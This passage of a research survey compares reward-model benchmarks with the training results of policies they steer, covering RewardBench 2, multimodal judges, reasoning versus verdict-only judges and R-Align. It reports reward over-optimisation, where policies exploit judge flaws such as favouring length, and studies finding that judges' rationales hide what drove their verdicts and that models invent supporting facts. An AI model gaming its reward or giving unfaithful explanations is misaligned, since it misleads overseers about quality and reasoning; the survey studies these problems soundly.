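| Skywork-Reward-V2 8B | 68.5% | 2 | 5 | 4 |
| Skywork-Reward-V2 1B | 66.9% | 3 | 3 | 3 |
| Skywork-Reward-V2 3B | 66.8% | 4 | 4 | 5 |
| InternLM2 20B | 65.9% | 5 | 6 | 6 |
| InternLM2 1.8B | 54.4% | 6 | 2 | 2 |

Across six reward models, the Spearman correlation between their ranking on the paper's benchmark and the ranking of the policies they steer is 0.26 for best-of-16 and 0.37 for PPO. Two older benchmarks of personal preferences did worse, with correlations between 0.03 and 0.14. The paper calls its benchmark "a faithful predictor" of how a reward model will steer a policy, but these results are far too weak to support that claim. With six models, a correlation has to reach about 0.89 to be significant at the 5% level.

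Most of the disagreement comes from one model, InternLM2 1.8B, which was barely better than chance on the benchmark but came second on both downstream tests. Without it, the correlations would be 0.70 and 0.90. Ma and colleagues defend the ranking by pointing out that they measured each model's accuracy on hundreds of pairs per domain. That makes the individual scores precise, but the sample is still only six models.

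The PPO results were also erratic. The policy trained with Skywork-Reward-V2 8B scored 0.36 on lifestyle questions and 0.02 on society questions, while the untrained policy scored about 0.15 and 0.14. The team omitted the usual Kullback-Leibler penalty, which may have contributed to the erratic results.

### Images and text

Yasunaga, Zettlemoyer and Ghazvininejad (2025), in *Multimodal RewardBench*, collected 5,211 expert-labelled examples in which a model answers questions about images. The best off-the-shelf judges they tested, Gemini 1.5 Pro and Claude 3.5 Sonnet, got 72% right. Hu and colleagues extended the idea to models that produce images. They collected 1,000 pairs for each of four tasks: generating images from text, editing images, writing answers that mix text and images, and reasoning with images.

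In results on Hu and colleagues' benchmark, updated in January 2026, Gemini 3 Pro was right on 75 to 80% of the pairs, GPT-5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro on 66 to 75%, and GPT-4o on 59%. People were right on more than 90%, partly because the benchmark keeps only pairs on which experts strongly agreed. Hu and colleagues report that scores on the benchmark correlate strongly with results from best-of-N sampling.

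Scalar models can also do well with images. Zhang, Yang and colleagues (2025), in *BaseReward*, trained a scalar model on 2.8 million preference pairs, starting from the vision-language model Qwen2.5-VL 7B. They compared it with R1-Reward, a GenRM of the same size that reasons before choosing between two responses:

| Benchmark | BaseReward (scalar) | R1-Reward (generative) |
|---|---|---|
| MM-RLHF-Reward Bench | 91.8% | 80.6% |
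| VL-RewardBench | 82.2% | 71.9% |
| Multimodal RewardBench | 72.8% | 82.2% |

The BaseReward team attributes the third result mainly to a lack of coding data, and BaseReward did score no better than chance on code (50.3%, compared with 79.6% for R1-Reward). But R1-Reward also led by almost 12 points on general correctness, so coding can't be the whole explanation. The order also changed between benchmarks in a more controlled test, in which the team trained a scalar model and a reasoning model on the same dataset of about 200,000 pairs. The scalar model led on VL-RewardBench by 75.6% to 71.4%, and the reasoning model led on Multimodal RewardBench by 82.2% to 64.5%.

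BaseReward takes much less computation to use than R1-Reward. For eight responses to a prompt, it produces eight scores, whereas the team ran R1-Reward on all 56 ordered pairs, with written reasoning each time. When they trained a smaller vision-language model with each, the one trained with BaseReward did better on seven of nine measures, mostly by about a point. The paper claims BaseReward did better on all nine, but its table shows R1-Reward slightly ahead on a general test and on maths.

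The same paper compares text and image judging directly by testing scalar models, built from eight vision-language models, on both kinds of benchmark. The rank correlation between the first RewardBench and the average image score is 1 − 6 × 52 / (8 × 63) = 0.38. The smallest model, with 1 billion parameters, came last on both, and without it the correlation falls to 0.07. A single weak model can therefore make two benchmarks appear to agree when their rankings of the stronger models are almost unrelated.

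### Other languages

General leaderboards are mostly in English. *M-RewardBench* (2024) covers 23 languages and found a significant gap between reward models' performance in English and in other languages. Models did better with good translations and in languages with more available text. These results predate the current models, so the size of the gap may have changed, but they still suggest that each language needs its own test. Ding and colleagues also list a benchmark for web agents, which carry out tasks on websites.

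### Choosing a judge for one task

A correlation doesn't tell a user how much accuracy they lose by trusting the general leaderboard. We can estimate that by taking the model with the highest general score in each comparison and looking up its score on the particular task:

| Task | General leader | Its score on the task | Best score in the group |
|---|---|---|---|
| Long answers (22 models) | Skywork-Reward-V2 8B | 71.5% | 74.9% |
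| Long inputs (12 models) | Skywork-Critic 8B | 29.6% | 42.7% |
| Role-play (11 models) | Skywork-Reward-V2 8B | 64.2% | 70.4% |
| Images (8 base models) | InternVL3 8B | 72.1% | 81.1% |

The general leader comes from RewardBench 2 for long answers and role-play, and from the first RewardBench for the other two. The loss is 3 to 13 points, larger than most gaps between neighbouring models on a leaderboard.

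An overall rank is more useful for ruling out very weak models than for choosing among strong ones, and GPT-4o's result in role-play is a reason for caution even when ruling models out. Scores for a single domain may carry over better. Gemini 2.5 Flash had the best maths score of the three leaders on RewardBench 2, and it also had the best reasoning score on long answers, where it was only sixth overall. Someone with a particular task should start with the closest domain score, check that the judges were tested the way they plan to use them (on pairs, lists or single responses), and then try the top few on their own examples.

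## Does a higher rank mean better training results?

A higher rank usually brings better results in best-of-N sampling, where a reward model only chooses among finished responses. In training, however, reward models near the bottom of a leaderboard produce poor policies, but above a modest level, rank is a poor predictor of how good the policy will become. In several experiments, training with the more accurate reward model produced a worse policy.

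### Choosing among 16 responses

Malik and colleagues compared RewardBench 2 scores with results in both uses. They tested best-of-N sampling with Tulu 3 8B SFT, an Ai2 language model that has had supervised fine-tuning but no preference training. The model wrote 16 responses to each prompt in seven evaluations, which cover grade-school maths, competition maths, coding, precise instructions, general chat, mixed reasoning problems and factual questions. Each of 113 reward models picked one response per prompt, and the team scored the picks as if they were the language model's only answers. The Pearson correlation, which is calculated from scores rather than ranks, was 0.87 between the reward models' RewardBench 2 averages and their averages on the seven evaluations.

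Of the domains, Factuality correlated most strongly with these results, and the maths domain predicted maths and coding results well. Focus and Ties were weaker predictors, but none of the seven evaluations directly tests the skills those two domains measure.

Two features of the test make the correlation look stronger than it would be for someone choosing among good reward models. The 113 models differed widely in quality, which raises any correlation. The team also deliberately chose a fairly weak language model. Stronger ones, such as Llama 3.1 8B Instruct, got so many of their 16 responses right that it mattered less which response was chosen. With these stronger models, reward models that did well on one evaluation no longer tended to do well on the others. Someone who already has a strong language model may therefore gain little from switching to a higher-ranked reward model.

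### Seventeen training runs

For the second test, Malik and colleagues used 17 of their own scalar reward models to train the same Tulu model with PPO. They measured each policy on nine tasks and reported the score of its best checkpoint. Tulu scored 54.1 before PPO. A version of Tulu trained without a reward model, using DPO on the same preference data as some of the reward models, scored 60.3.

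| Reward models | Number | RewardBench 2 | Best-of-16 average | Policy after PPO |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Built on Tulu, trained on data that includes Tulu's prompts | 9 | 49.8–68.5 | 48.0–53.8 | 59.5–60.7 |
| The same, but deliberately poor | 3 | 6.1–42.0 | 20.8–49.8 | 38.0–56.4 |
| Built on Tulu, trained only on Skywork's data | 2 | 65.6–66.7 | 49.2–50.0 | 57.0–58.5 |
| Built on Llama 3.1 8B Instruct | 3 | 69.4–72.9 | 54.7–56.4 | 54.5–56.4 |

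The nine reward models in the first row differ by almost 19 points on RewardBench 2, but the policies trained with them differ by only 1.2 points. The best policy came from a reward model that scored 55.6. The policy trained with the lowest-scoring reward model (49.8) reached 60.2, slightly better than the 59.8 reached with the highest-scoring one.

The reward models built on Llama had the highest benchmark scores and some of the worst training results. The one that scored 72.9 on RewardBench 2 raised the policy's score by only 0.4 points. Llama 3.1 8B Instruct and Tulu share the same base model, so a difference in later training was enough to cause the problem. The gap remained when the team repeated these runs with a weaker Kullback-Leibler penalty.

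Correlations calculated from the 17 individual results show how much the choice of reward models matters:

| RewardBench 2 score compared with | All 17 reward models | Without the three deliberately poor ones |
|---|---|---|
| Best-of-16 average | 0.92 | 0.66 |
| Policy after PPO | 0.72 | −0.72 |

The negative figure comes mainly from the Llama-based models, which score high but have a mismatch with the policy that the benchmark can't detect, so it doesn't mean that accuracy is harmful. Among the nine reward models that match the policy in both origin and prompts, accuracy has no clear relationship with training results.

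The Llama-based models were also the best of the 17 at picking from Tulu's responses, but they did badly at training Tulu. Although the two tests used different prompts and somewhat different evaluations, the contrast makes it unlikely that these reward models couldn't judge Tulu's writing. The problem more likely arose as the policy changed during training, or from how the reward models spaced their scores.

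Scores on other benchmarks were no better at predicting training results. The reward model that scored highest on the first RewardBench, at 89.3, produced a policy that reached 56.4, while one that scored 76.2 produced the best policy. Malik and colleagues advise developers to train their own base model with the recipe behind a top-ranked reward model instead of downloading the finished one.

### Checking against human votes

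Automated tests can miss things that users care about, so Frick and colleagues checked their benchmark, Preference Proxy Evaluations, against human judgments. They trained one base language model several times, using a different reward model each time, and put the trained models on Chatbot Arena. They then compared visitors' votes with the benchmark's 12 metrics, some of which measure whether a reward model is overconfident.

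This is how the team found the negative relationship between RewardBench scores and training results among top reward models. Votes on the finished policies are more direct evidence than another automated test, but the experiment covered only a selection of reward models. Ma and colleagues also tested only a selection, six scalar models, on Personalized RewardBench, and the benchmark predicted training results only weakly.

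### Reasoning judges and verdict-only judges

These experiments don't compare different kinds of generative judge. Raychev, Lile and Rafailov (2026), in *Scaling Laws for Generative Reward Models*, trained policies for creative writing with judges that reason before giving a verdict and with judges that give only a verdict. All their models came from the Qwen3 family. The experiment had four stages:

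1. The team fine-tuned a model with 32 billion parameters on 21,000 pairs of Reddit stories, treating the story with more votes as the better one. This reference judge, which the paper calls Gold, gives a verdict without reasoning. It agreed with the votes on 79% of 1,000 held-out pairs.
2. Gold labelled about 21,800 pairs of human-written stories. The team used them to train judges with 0.6 to 14 billion parameters, using supervised fine-tuning for the verdict-only judges and GRPO for the reasoning ones.
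3. Each judge then trained a policy through online DPO. At each step, the current policy wrote two stories for each prompt and the judge compared them in both orders. The system dropped pairs on which the two verdicts cancelled out and applied the DPO loss to the rest.
4. Every ten steps, the team saved a sample of the policy's stories. Gold compared stories from different points in training, and the team converted the results into Elo ratings.

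On the fixed test of human-written stories, the reasoning judge agreed with Gold more often than the verdict-only judge at every size. GRPO raised the 4-billion-parameter reasoning judge's agreement from 60.0% to 83.2%, whereas STaR reached only 60.7% and imitating a larger model's reasoning reached 64.7%.

As trainers, the judges ranked the other way round. Raychev and colleagues compared them in eight settings, matching the sizes of the judge and the policy. In seven, the verdict-only judge produced the policy with the higher peak rating:

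| Policy size | Judge size | Verdict-only judge's lead (peak Elo) | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.6B | 4B | −35 | −134 to 49 |
| 1.7B | 4B | 113 | 43 to 176 |
| 4B | 0.6B | 41 | −32 to 104 |
| 4B | 1.7B | 145 | 104 to 239 |
| 4B | 4B | 135 | 49 to 241 |
| 4B | 8B | 41 | −67 to 143 |
| 4B | 14B | 269 | 128 to 488 |
| 8B | 4B | 302 | 158 to 573 |

The average lead is 126 points. At that gap, Gold would pick the story by the verdict-only judge's policy about 67% of the time, and at 302 points, about 85% of the time. Five of the eight intervals lie entirely above zero. The intervals reflect only the uncertainty from the sample of comparisons, because the team trained each policy once. Another run with the same settings might give a different result.

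Peak ratings also depend partly on luck. In one run, the rating rose from 414 to 542 in ten steps, and the highest of about 47 such measurements will often be unusually high by chance. Averaging each run's five best ratings reduces the effect of luck, and the verdict-only judge still led in seven of the eight settings, by an average of 107 points.

The policies trained by reasoning judges also lost more of their gains, falling an average of 130 points from their peak by the end of training, compared with 60 for the others. With a 4-billion-parameter reasoning judge, the largest policy peaked at around step 130 of 460, while the two smallest peaked near the end.

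In a separate experiment, a reasoning judge's accuracy on the fixed test rose from 59.7% to 82.3% over 300 training steps. But the version from step 250, though less accurate at 79.2%, trained a better policy than the final version.

Larger differences in accuracy did matter. Judges trained on Gold's labels produced policies that peaked much higher than those produced by off-the-shelf judges of the same size. The peaks were 803 compared with 542 for judges that reasoned, and 961 compared with 476 for judges that gave only verdicts. This resembles the result for RewardBench 2, whose scores helped to identify very poor reward models but not to choose among decent ones.

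Larger judges generally helped, even beyond the size of the policy. With a 4-billion-parameter policy, the best verdict-only judge had 14 billion parameters, but among reasoning judges, the one with 8 billion slightly outperformed the one with 14 billion.

### Can the reference judge be trusted?

The comparison used GRPO to train the reasoning judges and supervised fine-tuning to train the verdict-only judges, so either the reasoning or the training method could explain why models trained with the reasoning judges did worse.

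The ratings also depend on Gold, which is itself a verdict-only Qwen3 model. Raychev and colleagues suggest that fine-tuned judges may revert to the preferences of their base models on stories unlike those in their training data. If so, Gold and the smaller verdict-only judges might share preferences that reasoning judges lack, which would explain part of the lead. They propose comparing Gold with its untuned version on early and late stories, but have not run that test.

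The team tried a different judge, a Qwen3 model with 235 billion parameters, on 80 pairs of stories from the policies' best checkpoints. It preferred the story from the policy trained with the verdict-only judge in 42 pairs (52.5%, with a 95% interval of 41.7% to 63.1%), so the check neither confirms nor rules out an advantage. It preferred that policy's story in 17 of 40 pairs when the policies' judges had 4 billion parameters, and in 25 of 40 when they had 14 billion. The larger model is also a verdict-only Qwen3 judge, so even a clear result would not have been fully independent.

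A high rating from Gold doesn't guarantee good writing either. When the policy and judge both had 4 billion parameters, 94% of the stories from the verdict-only judge's best policy began with the same line. Gold only compares stories for the same prompt, so it can't penalise a policy for repeating an opening across prompts, which a person who read several of the stories would notice immediately.

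The reversal was therefore found for two ways of training a judge, on one task, with one reference model, Gold. It is still a problem for leaderboards because, when measured against Gold, the reasoning judges were more accurate on fixed pairs, but the policies they trained usually scored lower.

### The policy moves away from the test

A benchmark uses a fixed set of responses, but a policy in training keeps producing new ones. In the creative writing experiment, the judges learned from stories by people and then compared stories by a model that changed at every step. Their accuracy on human stories may not carry over to the model's stories, and it may carry over less well for one kind of judge than the other. Raychev and colleagues could not measure this directly, because their records do not reliably link each verdict to its stories.

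Average accuracy also counts every mistake equally, but the effect of a reversed label on the DPO update depends on the pair. A mistake on two near-identical stories may barely affect the policy, while a mistake on a pair that contrasts two styles can push it towards the wrong style. Two judges that are right 80% of the time can therefore move a policy in quite different directions.

Unfamiliar prompts cause similar trouble. *Nemotron-Cascade* (Wang, Lee and colleagues, 2025) describes how NVIDIA trained a series of reasoning models. The first stage of reinforcement learning used a scalar reward model. When the team included prompts unlike those in the reward model's training data, training often became unstable or collapsed. They therefore used only prompts that the reward model had seen, and left out maths and competitive programming, where programs give more reliable rewards. In an early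 experiment, including maths prompts lowered the policy's score on a 2025 maths competition by 2%.

The runs by Malik and colleagues partly fit this explanation. Policies trained with Tulu-based reward models scored 57.0 and 58.5 when the reward models' training data came only from Skywork. For the nine reward models in the table's first row, the training data also included Tulu's prompts, and the resulting policies all scored at least 59.5. But unfamiliar prompts can't explain the Llama-based results, since the training data for those three reward models also included Tulu's prompts.

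### The policy exploits the judge's mistakes

Training also pushes the policy toward whatever a reward model overrates. If longer answers tend to get higher scores, the policy will write longer answers whether or not they are better. The reward keeps rising while quality stalls or falls, which researchers call reward over-optimisation.

In one run with a reasoning judge, for example, both judge and policy had 4 billion parameters. Between steps 320 and 460, the policy's rating from its own judge rose from 1,808 to 1,972, while its rating from Gold fell from 803 to 501. The two scales are separate, so only the directions are comparable. By the end, the policy's Gold rating was slightly below that of a policy trained with an off-the-shelf reasoning judge, although its peak had been far higher.

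Best-of-N sampling is less vulnerable than training to a reward model's flaws because it can exploit only the flaws that show up when scoring N responses. Training makes responses that exploit these flaws more common, so the next round contains more of them to reward. Best-of-N sampling can still go wrong if the reward model is poor enough. On the coding part of Preference Proxy Evaluations, for example, the scalar model InternLM2 7B scored the correct program higher in only 44% of pairs.

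Wang and colleagues found that larger reward models were harder to exploit. They trained four reward models from the Qwen2.5 series, with 7 to 72 billion parameters, and used each to train the same 7-billion-parameter policy. From smallest to largest, the reward models scored 92.0%, 93.2%, 93.6% and 95.2% on the first RewardBench. They measured the resulting policies on Arena-Hard, with and without a correction for length and formatting.

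With the 7-billion-parameter reward model, much of the policy's improvement disappeared after the correction, and the training records showed that the policy had earned higher rewards by writing longer responses. With the 72-billion-parameter model, response length stayed much more stable and the corrected score was the highest of the four. The policy also did about 3% better on the 2025 maths competition than with the smallest reward model, but its coding results differed by less than 1%.

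In this series, the reward model with the highest RewardBench score trained the best policy. But the scores spanned only 3 points, and they did not show that the smallest model would reward length. Wang and colleagues suspect that score differences above 90% on RewardBench are a poor guide to usefulness, because a reward model's particular weaknesses matter more at that level. They also report that their highest-scoring reward models did not always train the best policies, though they attribute part of this to random variation between runs.

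Developers can partly make up for a weak reward model by changing the training method. With the 7-billion-parameter model, Wang and colleagues limited how far the policy could drift, changed how they averaged the loss over long responses, and squeezed extreme rewards into the range from −1 to 1. Training then stayed stable for 950 steps instead of 350, and the policy's best Arena-Hard score rose from 46.6 to 50.8. The 72-billion-parameter model didn't need these measures. A leaderboard rank doesn't reflect such choices because it describes only the reward model.

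Even with the largest reward model, training lowered an 8-billion-parameter policy's score on IFEval, where programs check whether responses obey exact instructions, from 70.8 to 50.1, while raising its Arena-Hard score from 70.0 to 90.1. Wang and colleagues attribute the fall partly to a conflict between the qualities people prefer and strict obedience to instructions. A later stage of training, with rewards from programs, raised the IFEval score again, and the finished model reached 90.2.

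Limiting the policy's drift also slows learning. Raychev and colleagues used a verdict-only judge and varied β, the DPO parameter that sets this limit. In the part of the data that also records drift, the policy's peak Gold rating was 357 at the strictest setting and 1,122 at the loosest. By Gold's ratings, limiting drift in that range did more harm than any exploitation it prevented would have done.

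### Rewards that barely differ

A reward model can also rank every response correctly and still be a slow teacher. Razin, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *What Makes a Reward Model a Good Teacher?*, trace the problem to reward variance, which measures how widely a reward model spreads its scores over the responses that a policy is likely to write. If r is the score of a response to a given prompt and r̄ is the average score, then

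variance = average of (r − r̄)²

Accuracy depends only on the order of the scores, while variance depends on the distances between them. Suppose a policy is equally likely to write four responses, and A is truly the best, followed by B, C and D. Here are the scores from two invented reward models:

| | A | B | C | D | Pairs in the right order | Variance |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Accurate model | 0.03 | 0.02 | 0.01 | 0.00 | 6 of 6 | 0.000125 |
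| Less accurate model | 0.80 | 0.90 | 0.10 | 0.00 | 5 of 6 | 0.1625 |

The accurate model would do better on a leaderboard. But it gives almost the same reward to every response, so the policy has little to gain from changing. The other model ranks A and B in the wrong order but scores these two good responses well above the bad ones, C and D, which the policy quickly learns to avoid.

Razin and colleagues prove a lower limit on the time that training takes to raise the average reward by a fixed amount. Other things being equal, the limit grows in proportion to

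1 / (variance)^(1/3)

This comes to 20 for the accurate model and about 1.8 for the other, so the accurate model's minimum training time is about 11 times as long. The limit applies to the true quality of the responses as well as to the reward model's own scores. Low variance guarantees slow training, but high variance doesn't guarantee that training is fast or that it improves the responses. If a reward model spreads its scores widely but ranks responses badly, training can quickly make the responses worse.

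Multiplying every score by ten multiplies the variance by 100 without adding information, so variance is comparable between reward models only when their scores are on a common scale. GRPO divides the rewards for each prompt by their standard deviation, which would give the accurate model's four evenly spaced scores the same weight as scores a hundred times further apart. Razin and colleagues report that their conclusions still hold in experiments with GRPO despite this rescaling, on models of up to 8 billion parameters. They also found cases where a policy did better with an imperfect reward model than with the true reward, because the imperfect one had higher variance.

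Some of the proofs need simplifying assumptions. To show that a less accurate reward model can train a policy faster, Razin and colleagues treat the policy as a table with a separate adjustable value for each possible response. A real language model shares its weights across all responses, so learning from one changes the others.

The theory may also explain why the origin of a reward model matters. The same reward model can give clearly different scores to one policy's likely responses and nearly equal scores to another's, so no reward model is best for every policy. This might be why Tulu did so poorly when trained with the Llama-based reward models, but Malik and colleagues did not report reward variance for those runs.

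Low variance can't directly explain the results of Raychev and colleagues, because online DPO uses only which of two stories the judge preferred, not by how much. Low variance is a greater risk with generative judges that grade each response separately, since identical grades have zero variance even if the judge would rank the responses correctly in pairs.

A developer can check for this before training by sampling several responses from the policy to each of a few hundred prompts, scoring them with each candidate reward model, and comparing the spreads of the scores on a common scale. Leaderboard maintainers can't run this check in advance, because the result depends on the policy being trained.

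## Why can two judges with equal scores train different models?

Two judges can pick the same winner for different reasons, and label accuracy measures only whether they picked the right one. If a judge relies on something that often accompanies quality, such as a tidy layout, a policy trained with that judge can learn to produce tidy layouts without writing better answers. *R-Align* (Lai, Huang and colleagues, 2026) tested this explanation on two generative judges with almost identical benchmark scores.

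Lai and colleagues compared Qwen3-14B, used as an off-the-shelf judge, with RRM-32B, a GenRM trained to judge. The two scored 74.1% and 74.7% on HelpSteer3, a set of human preferences with written reviews, 87.9% and 88.5% on RewardBench 2 split into pairs, and 65.2% and 65.1% on PPE's human votes. Each judge was then used to train a separate copy of Qwen3-8B with PPO. For every prompt, the judge compared the policy's response with one that another model had written in advance, and the policy received +1 if the judge preferred its response and −1 otherwise.

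The reward rose steadily in both runs. The policy's average score on maths, science, coding, instruction following and chat kept improving with Qwen3-14B as the judge, but collapsed with RRM-32B. Both runs had the same penalty for long responses, so the policy trained with RRM-32B probably didn't just learn to write more.

### Right verdict, wrong reason

In the paper's main example, a user writes that a presentation went terribly and that they froze in front of everyone. Response A sympathises and offers three pieces of advice in a bulleted list. Response B explains that such anxiety involves the amygdala and tells the user to practise more. The judge correctly prefers A, but its rationale praises the bulleted list for being easy to scan and never mentions empathy. Lai and colleagues call this spurious correctness, and measure it as a share of the correct verdicts:

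spurious correctness = correct verdicts with a rejected rationale / all correct verdicts

On HelpSteer3, the spurious correctness rate was 40.0% for Qwen3-14B and 59.0% for RRM-32B. Out of 1,000 pairs, Qwen3-14B would get 741 right, about 445 of them with an acceptable rationale. RRM-32B would get 747 right, about 306 of them with an acceptable rationale. The paper's fidelity score is the share of all pairs that a judge gets right with an acceptable rationale, which was 44.5% for Qwen3-14B and 30.6% for RRM-32B. RRM-32B also had a much higher spurious correctness rate than Qwen3-14B on RewardBench 2 (36.7% to 20.1%) and PPE (62.4% to 36.9%).

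A second model determines whether a rationale is acceptable by comparing it with a reference rationale. It first identifies the decisive difference between the responses, such as a factual error, then checks whether the judge's rationale includes that difference. A rationale fails if it is vague, such as "A is more detailed", or if it cites tone when the real problem is a miscalculation.

Training a model as a judge didn't guarantee good rationales. Of the 14 judges from other developers in the main comparison, RRM-32B had the highest rate on HelpSteer3. The RM-R1 version that started from a reasoning model was next, at 50.7%, while the version that started from an ordinary chat model had a rate of 32.9%. Only the chat-model version had imitated a stronger model's explanations before reinforcement learning, which may account for the difference. Lai and colleagues also report lower rates for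 models that reason at length before answering. This holds for GPT-5, Claude Sonnet 4.5 and a small Qwen3 model, but DeepSeek-V3.2 had a higher rate with reasoning on all three benchmarks.

### Rewarding the reason as well

R-Align, the paper's training method, changes how the usual reinforcement learning rewards the judge. The judge receives a reward of 1 if its verdict matches the label and the second model accepts its rationale, and 0 otherwise. Gemini 3 Pro would have been too expensive to call for every judgement during training, so an open model, GPT-OSS-120B, checked the rationales. As a judge, GPT-OSS-120B had a spurious correctness rate of 37.9% on HelpSteer3, but comparing a rationale with a reference is easier than writing a rationale.

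The team trained judges of two sizes with R-Align and with verdict-only reinforcement learning. They then used each judge to train Qwen3-8B, which averaged 53.9 over eight tests beforehand:

| Judge | Label accuracy, HelpSteer3 | Spurious correctness | Fidelity score | Policy's average after training |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-8B, untrained | 72.9% | 45.8% | 39.5% | 58.1 |
| Qwen3-8B, verdict only | 72.9% | 44.6% | 40.4% | 57.6 |
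| Qwen3-8B, R-Align | 73.1% | 34.6% | 47.8% | 59.7 |
| Qwen3-14B, untrained | 74.1% | 40.0% | 44.5% | 59.1 |
| Qwen3-14B, verdict only | 75.5% | 46.9% | 40.1% | 59.4 |
| Qwen3-14B, R-Align | 76.3% | 29.2% | 54.0% | 61.7 |

At 14 billion parameters, verdict-only training made the judge more accurate but its rationales worse, raising spurious correctness from 40.0% to 46.9%. R-Align lowered the rate to 29.2%. At 8 billion parameters, verdict-only training slightly reduced the rate on HelpSteer3 but increased it on the other two benchmarks, so it does not always make spurious correctness more common.

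R-Align produced the better policy at both judge sizes, by 2.1 and 2.3 points. Most of the gain came from chat. With the 14-billion-parameter judges, the R-Align policy scored 92.6 on WildBench, which uses requests from real users, and the verdict-only policy scored 88.1. On Arena-Hard, they scored 60.2 and 55.9. With the smaller judges, the policy's score on a 2025 maths competition fell from 67.6 to 58.3 after verdict-only training, but only to 64.2 with R-Align. However, its score on IFBench, a test of following precise instructions, fell from 32.0 to 26.9 with R-Align and only to 30.3 with the verdict-only judge.

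The untrained 14-billion-parameter judge does not fit the theory neatly. It had a lower rate of spurious correctness than its verdict-only version, but the two trained almost equally good policies.

### How strong is the evidence?

Lai and colleagues report that a judge's fidelity score on HelpSteer3 has a 0.95 correlation with the average score of the policy it trains, compared with only 0.37 for label accuracy. The calculation includes the six judges in the table and RRM-32B, whose collapse accounts for much of the difference. For the six judges alone, the correlations are 0.90 for fidelity and 0.81 for label accuracy. Fidelity still has the higher correlation, as it does on the other two benchmarks, but six judges are too few to establish a difference of that size.

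RRM-32B may also have trained the policy poorly because it is built on a different generation of Qwen model, while Qwen3-14B is from the same generation as the policy. Malik and colleagues found that scalar reward models of different origin from the policy trained it badly despite high scores. The comparison between R-Align and verdict-only training is better evidence because it keeps the base model, the data and the policy the same.

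The grading is a separate concern, because Gemini 3 Pro wrote the reference rationales, graded the other models against them and was also one of the models compared. It had the lowest spurious correctness, at 5.6% on HelpSteer3 and below 2% on the other two benchmarks, but one would expect a model to agree with its own references. GPT-5 with reasoning came second on all three, ahead of Gemini 2.5 Pro, so the grader didn't obviously favour Google's models in general.

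To check Gemini's grading, people repeated the task on 53 HelpSteer3 cases in which Qwen3-14B had reached the right verdict. Gemini's decisions matched theirs with an F1 score of 0.90. F1 combines precision (how many of the grader's positive decisions were right) with recall (how many of the true positives it found). If "acceptable" counts as positive and 40% of the rationales were bad, a grader that accepted everything would score 0.75, considerably less than Gemini. But the check covers only one judge and a small sample. HelpSteer3 is also the only one of the three benchmarks for which Gemini's references summarise human reviews. For the other two, Gemini was told which response had won and wrote a justification, which may differ from the reasons of the people who chose it.

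Wang, Wang and colleagues (2026) compared rationales directly with human reviews in *Reward Modeling from Natural Language Human Feedback*. They found flawed rationales behind 26.1% of Gemini 2.5 Pro's correct verdicts on HelpSteer3's validation set. *R-Align* reports a lower rate, 12.4%, for the same model on HelpSteer3. The two papers define a match differently, so the measured rate of spurious correctness depends on the grading as well as the judge.

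In *Outcome Accuracy is Not Enough*, Wang, Liu and colleagues (2026) set a stricter test, using GPT-5 to break human reviews into separate points and count how many appeared among a judge's five most important reasons. The best of 19 models recovered only about 40%. In one item, a user asks for advertisements for a product called Tips, with a 100-character limit. OpenAI's o3 and o3-mini both chose the right response. But o3 noticed that the rejected response exceeded the limit and left out the product's name, while o3-mini praised the better response's emoji and clear labels and made none of the reviewers' four points.

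There can be more than one good reason to prefer a response, so a rationale that doesn't match the reference may still be sound. Lai and colleagues acknowledge this but reply that strong models rarely fail their test, which suggests that the main reason is usually clear. This evidence is weaker when a strong model wrote the references.

### Does the rationale show what caused the verdict?

A judge's rationale often doesn't show how it reached its verdict. *R-Align*'s grader compares two texts, so it can approve a good rationale for a verdict that the judge reached in some other way. *The Silent Judge* (2025) labelled responses as written by a person or by a language model. Judges favoured responses with the "human" label, but their explanations cited clarity, fluency and completeness and never mentioned the label. In a similar test, *The Judge Who Never Admits* (2026) found that the share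 of explanations acknowledging the label was typically 0% and rarely above 2%.

*Post-Hoc Reasoning in Chain of Thought* (2026) reports similar evidence from general language models. A model's final answer could be predicted from its internal activity before it had written any reasoning. Altering that activity changed the answer, and the model sometimes invented facts to support the new one.

*Is Chain-of-Thought Really Not Explainability?* (2025) argues that reasoning can be faithful without naming the hint that influenced it. An explanation can leave out one cause and still describe others that mattered. Mentioning a hint is also weak evidence that the model relied on it, since the model may repeat the hint only to reject it.

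Written reasoning seems to affect some verdicts. *Are We on the Right Way to Assessing LLM-as-a-Judge?* (2025) reports that when judges were told to answer without an explanation, Qwen3-30B's verdicts on difficult comparisons became 52% less stable, while DeepSeek-V3's remained stable. Perhaps only weaker judges need to write out their reasoning to work out an answer.

A more direct way to look for causes is to change something irrelevant and see whether the verdict or explanation changes. *Faithful or Fabricated?* (2026) proposes this for judges that rank summaries. In the presentation example, we could remove the bullets from response A and run the judge again. If it now picks B, the bullets caused the first verdict, regardless of the rationale.

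The distinction matters less for training than one might expect, because the policy receives only the verdict. A bad rationale does no harm by itself, but it is a sign that the judge may choose wrongly when one response has the bullets and another has the empathy. R-Align trained better policies, which suggests that supervising the rationale also improved the verdicts, even if the rationale doesn't reveal how the judge reached them. A judge can also be useful without writing a rationale, because judges that wrote none trained the better creative-writing policies in most of the runs by Raychev and colleagues.

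### Other ways to supervise the reasoning

Wang, Wang and colleagues compare the judge's critique with one written by a person. The judge gets 0 for a wrong verdict and 1 for a right one, plus a bonus if the main points of the two critiques overlap enough. Having the human critique makes the check much more reliable. In a test on 49 hand-labelled cases, Gemini 2.5 Pro classified critiques correctly 73% of the time on its own and 92% of the time when given the core points of the human critique. GPT-5 mini, which did the checking during training, improved from 49% to 86%.

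Few datasets contain human critiques, so the team trained a scalar model to predict the bonus for pairs without them. They had to keep updating it because the judge's critiques changed during training and the predictions became less accurate. Giving the bonus only to pairs that had human critiques was worse than using no bonus.

The paper reports an average of 64.8% over seven benchmarks for its critique-trained judge with 7 billion parameters, but the seven scores average 63.4%. Without the critique reward, the average was 61.6%, so the gain is about 1.8 points. The judges differed more when they were put to use. Wang, Wang and colleagues trained one policy with the critique-trained judge and another with a verdict-only judge, and four language models compared the results on Arena-Hard. The policy trained with the critique-trained judge won 52.3% of the comparisons and the other won 39.4%.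 It came out ahead with all four models, by about 5 to 23 points, and its responses were shorter. In best-of-8 sampling on a coding test, the critique-trained judge raised the share of problems solved from 77.1% to 86.0%. The verdict-only judge lowered it to 75.0%, slightly worse than taking a response at random.

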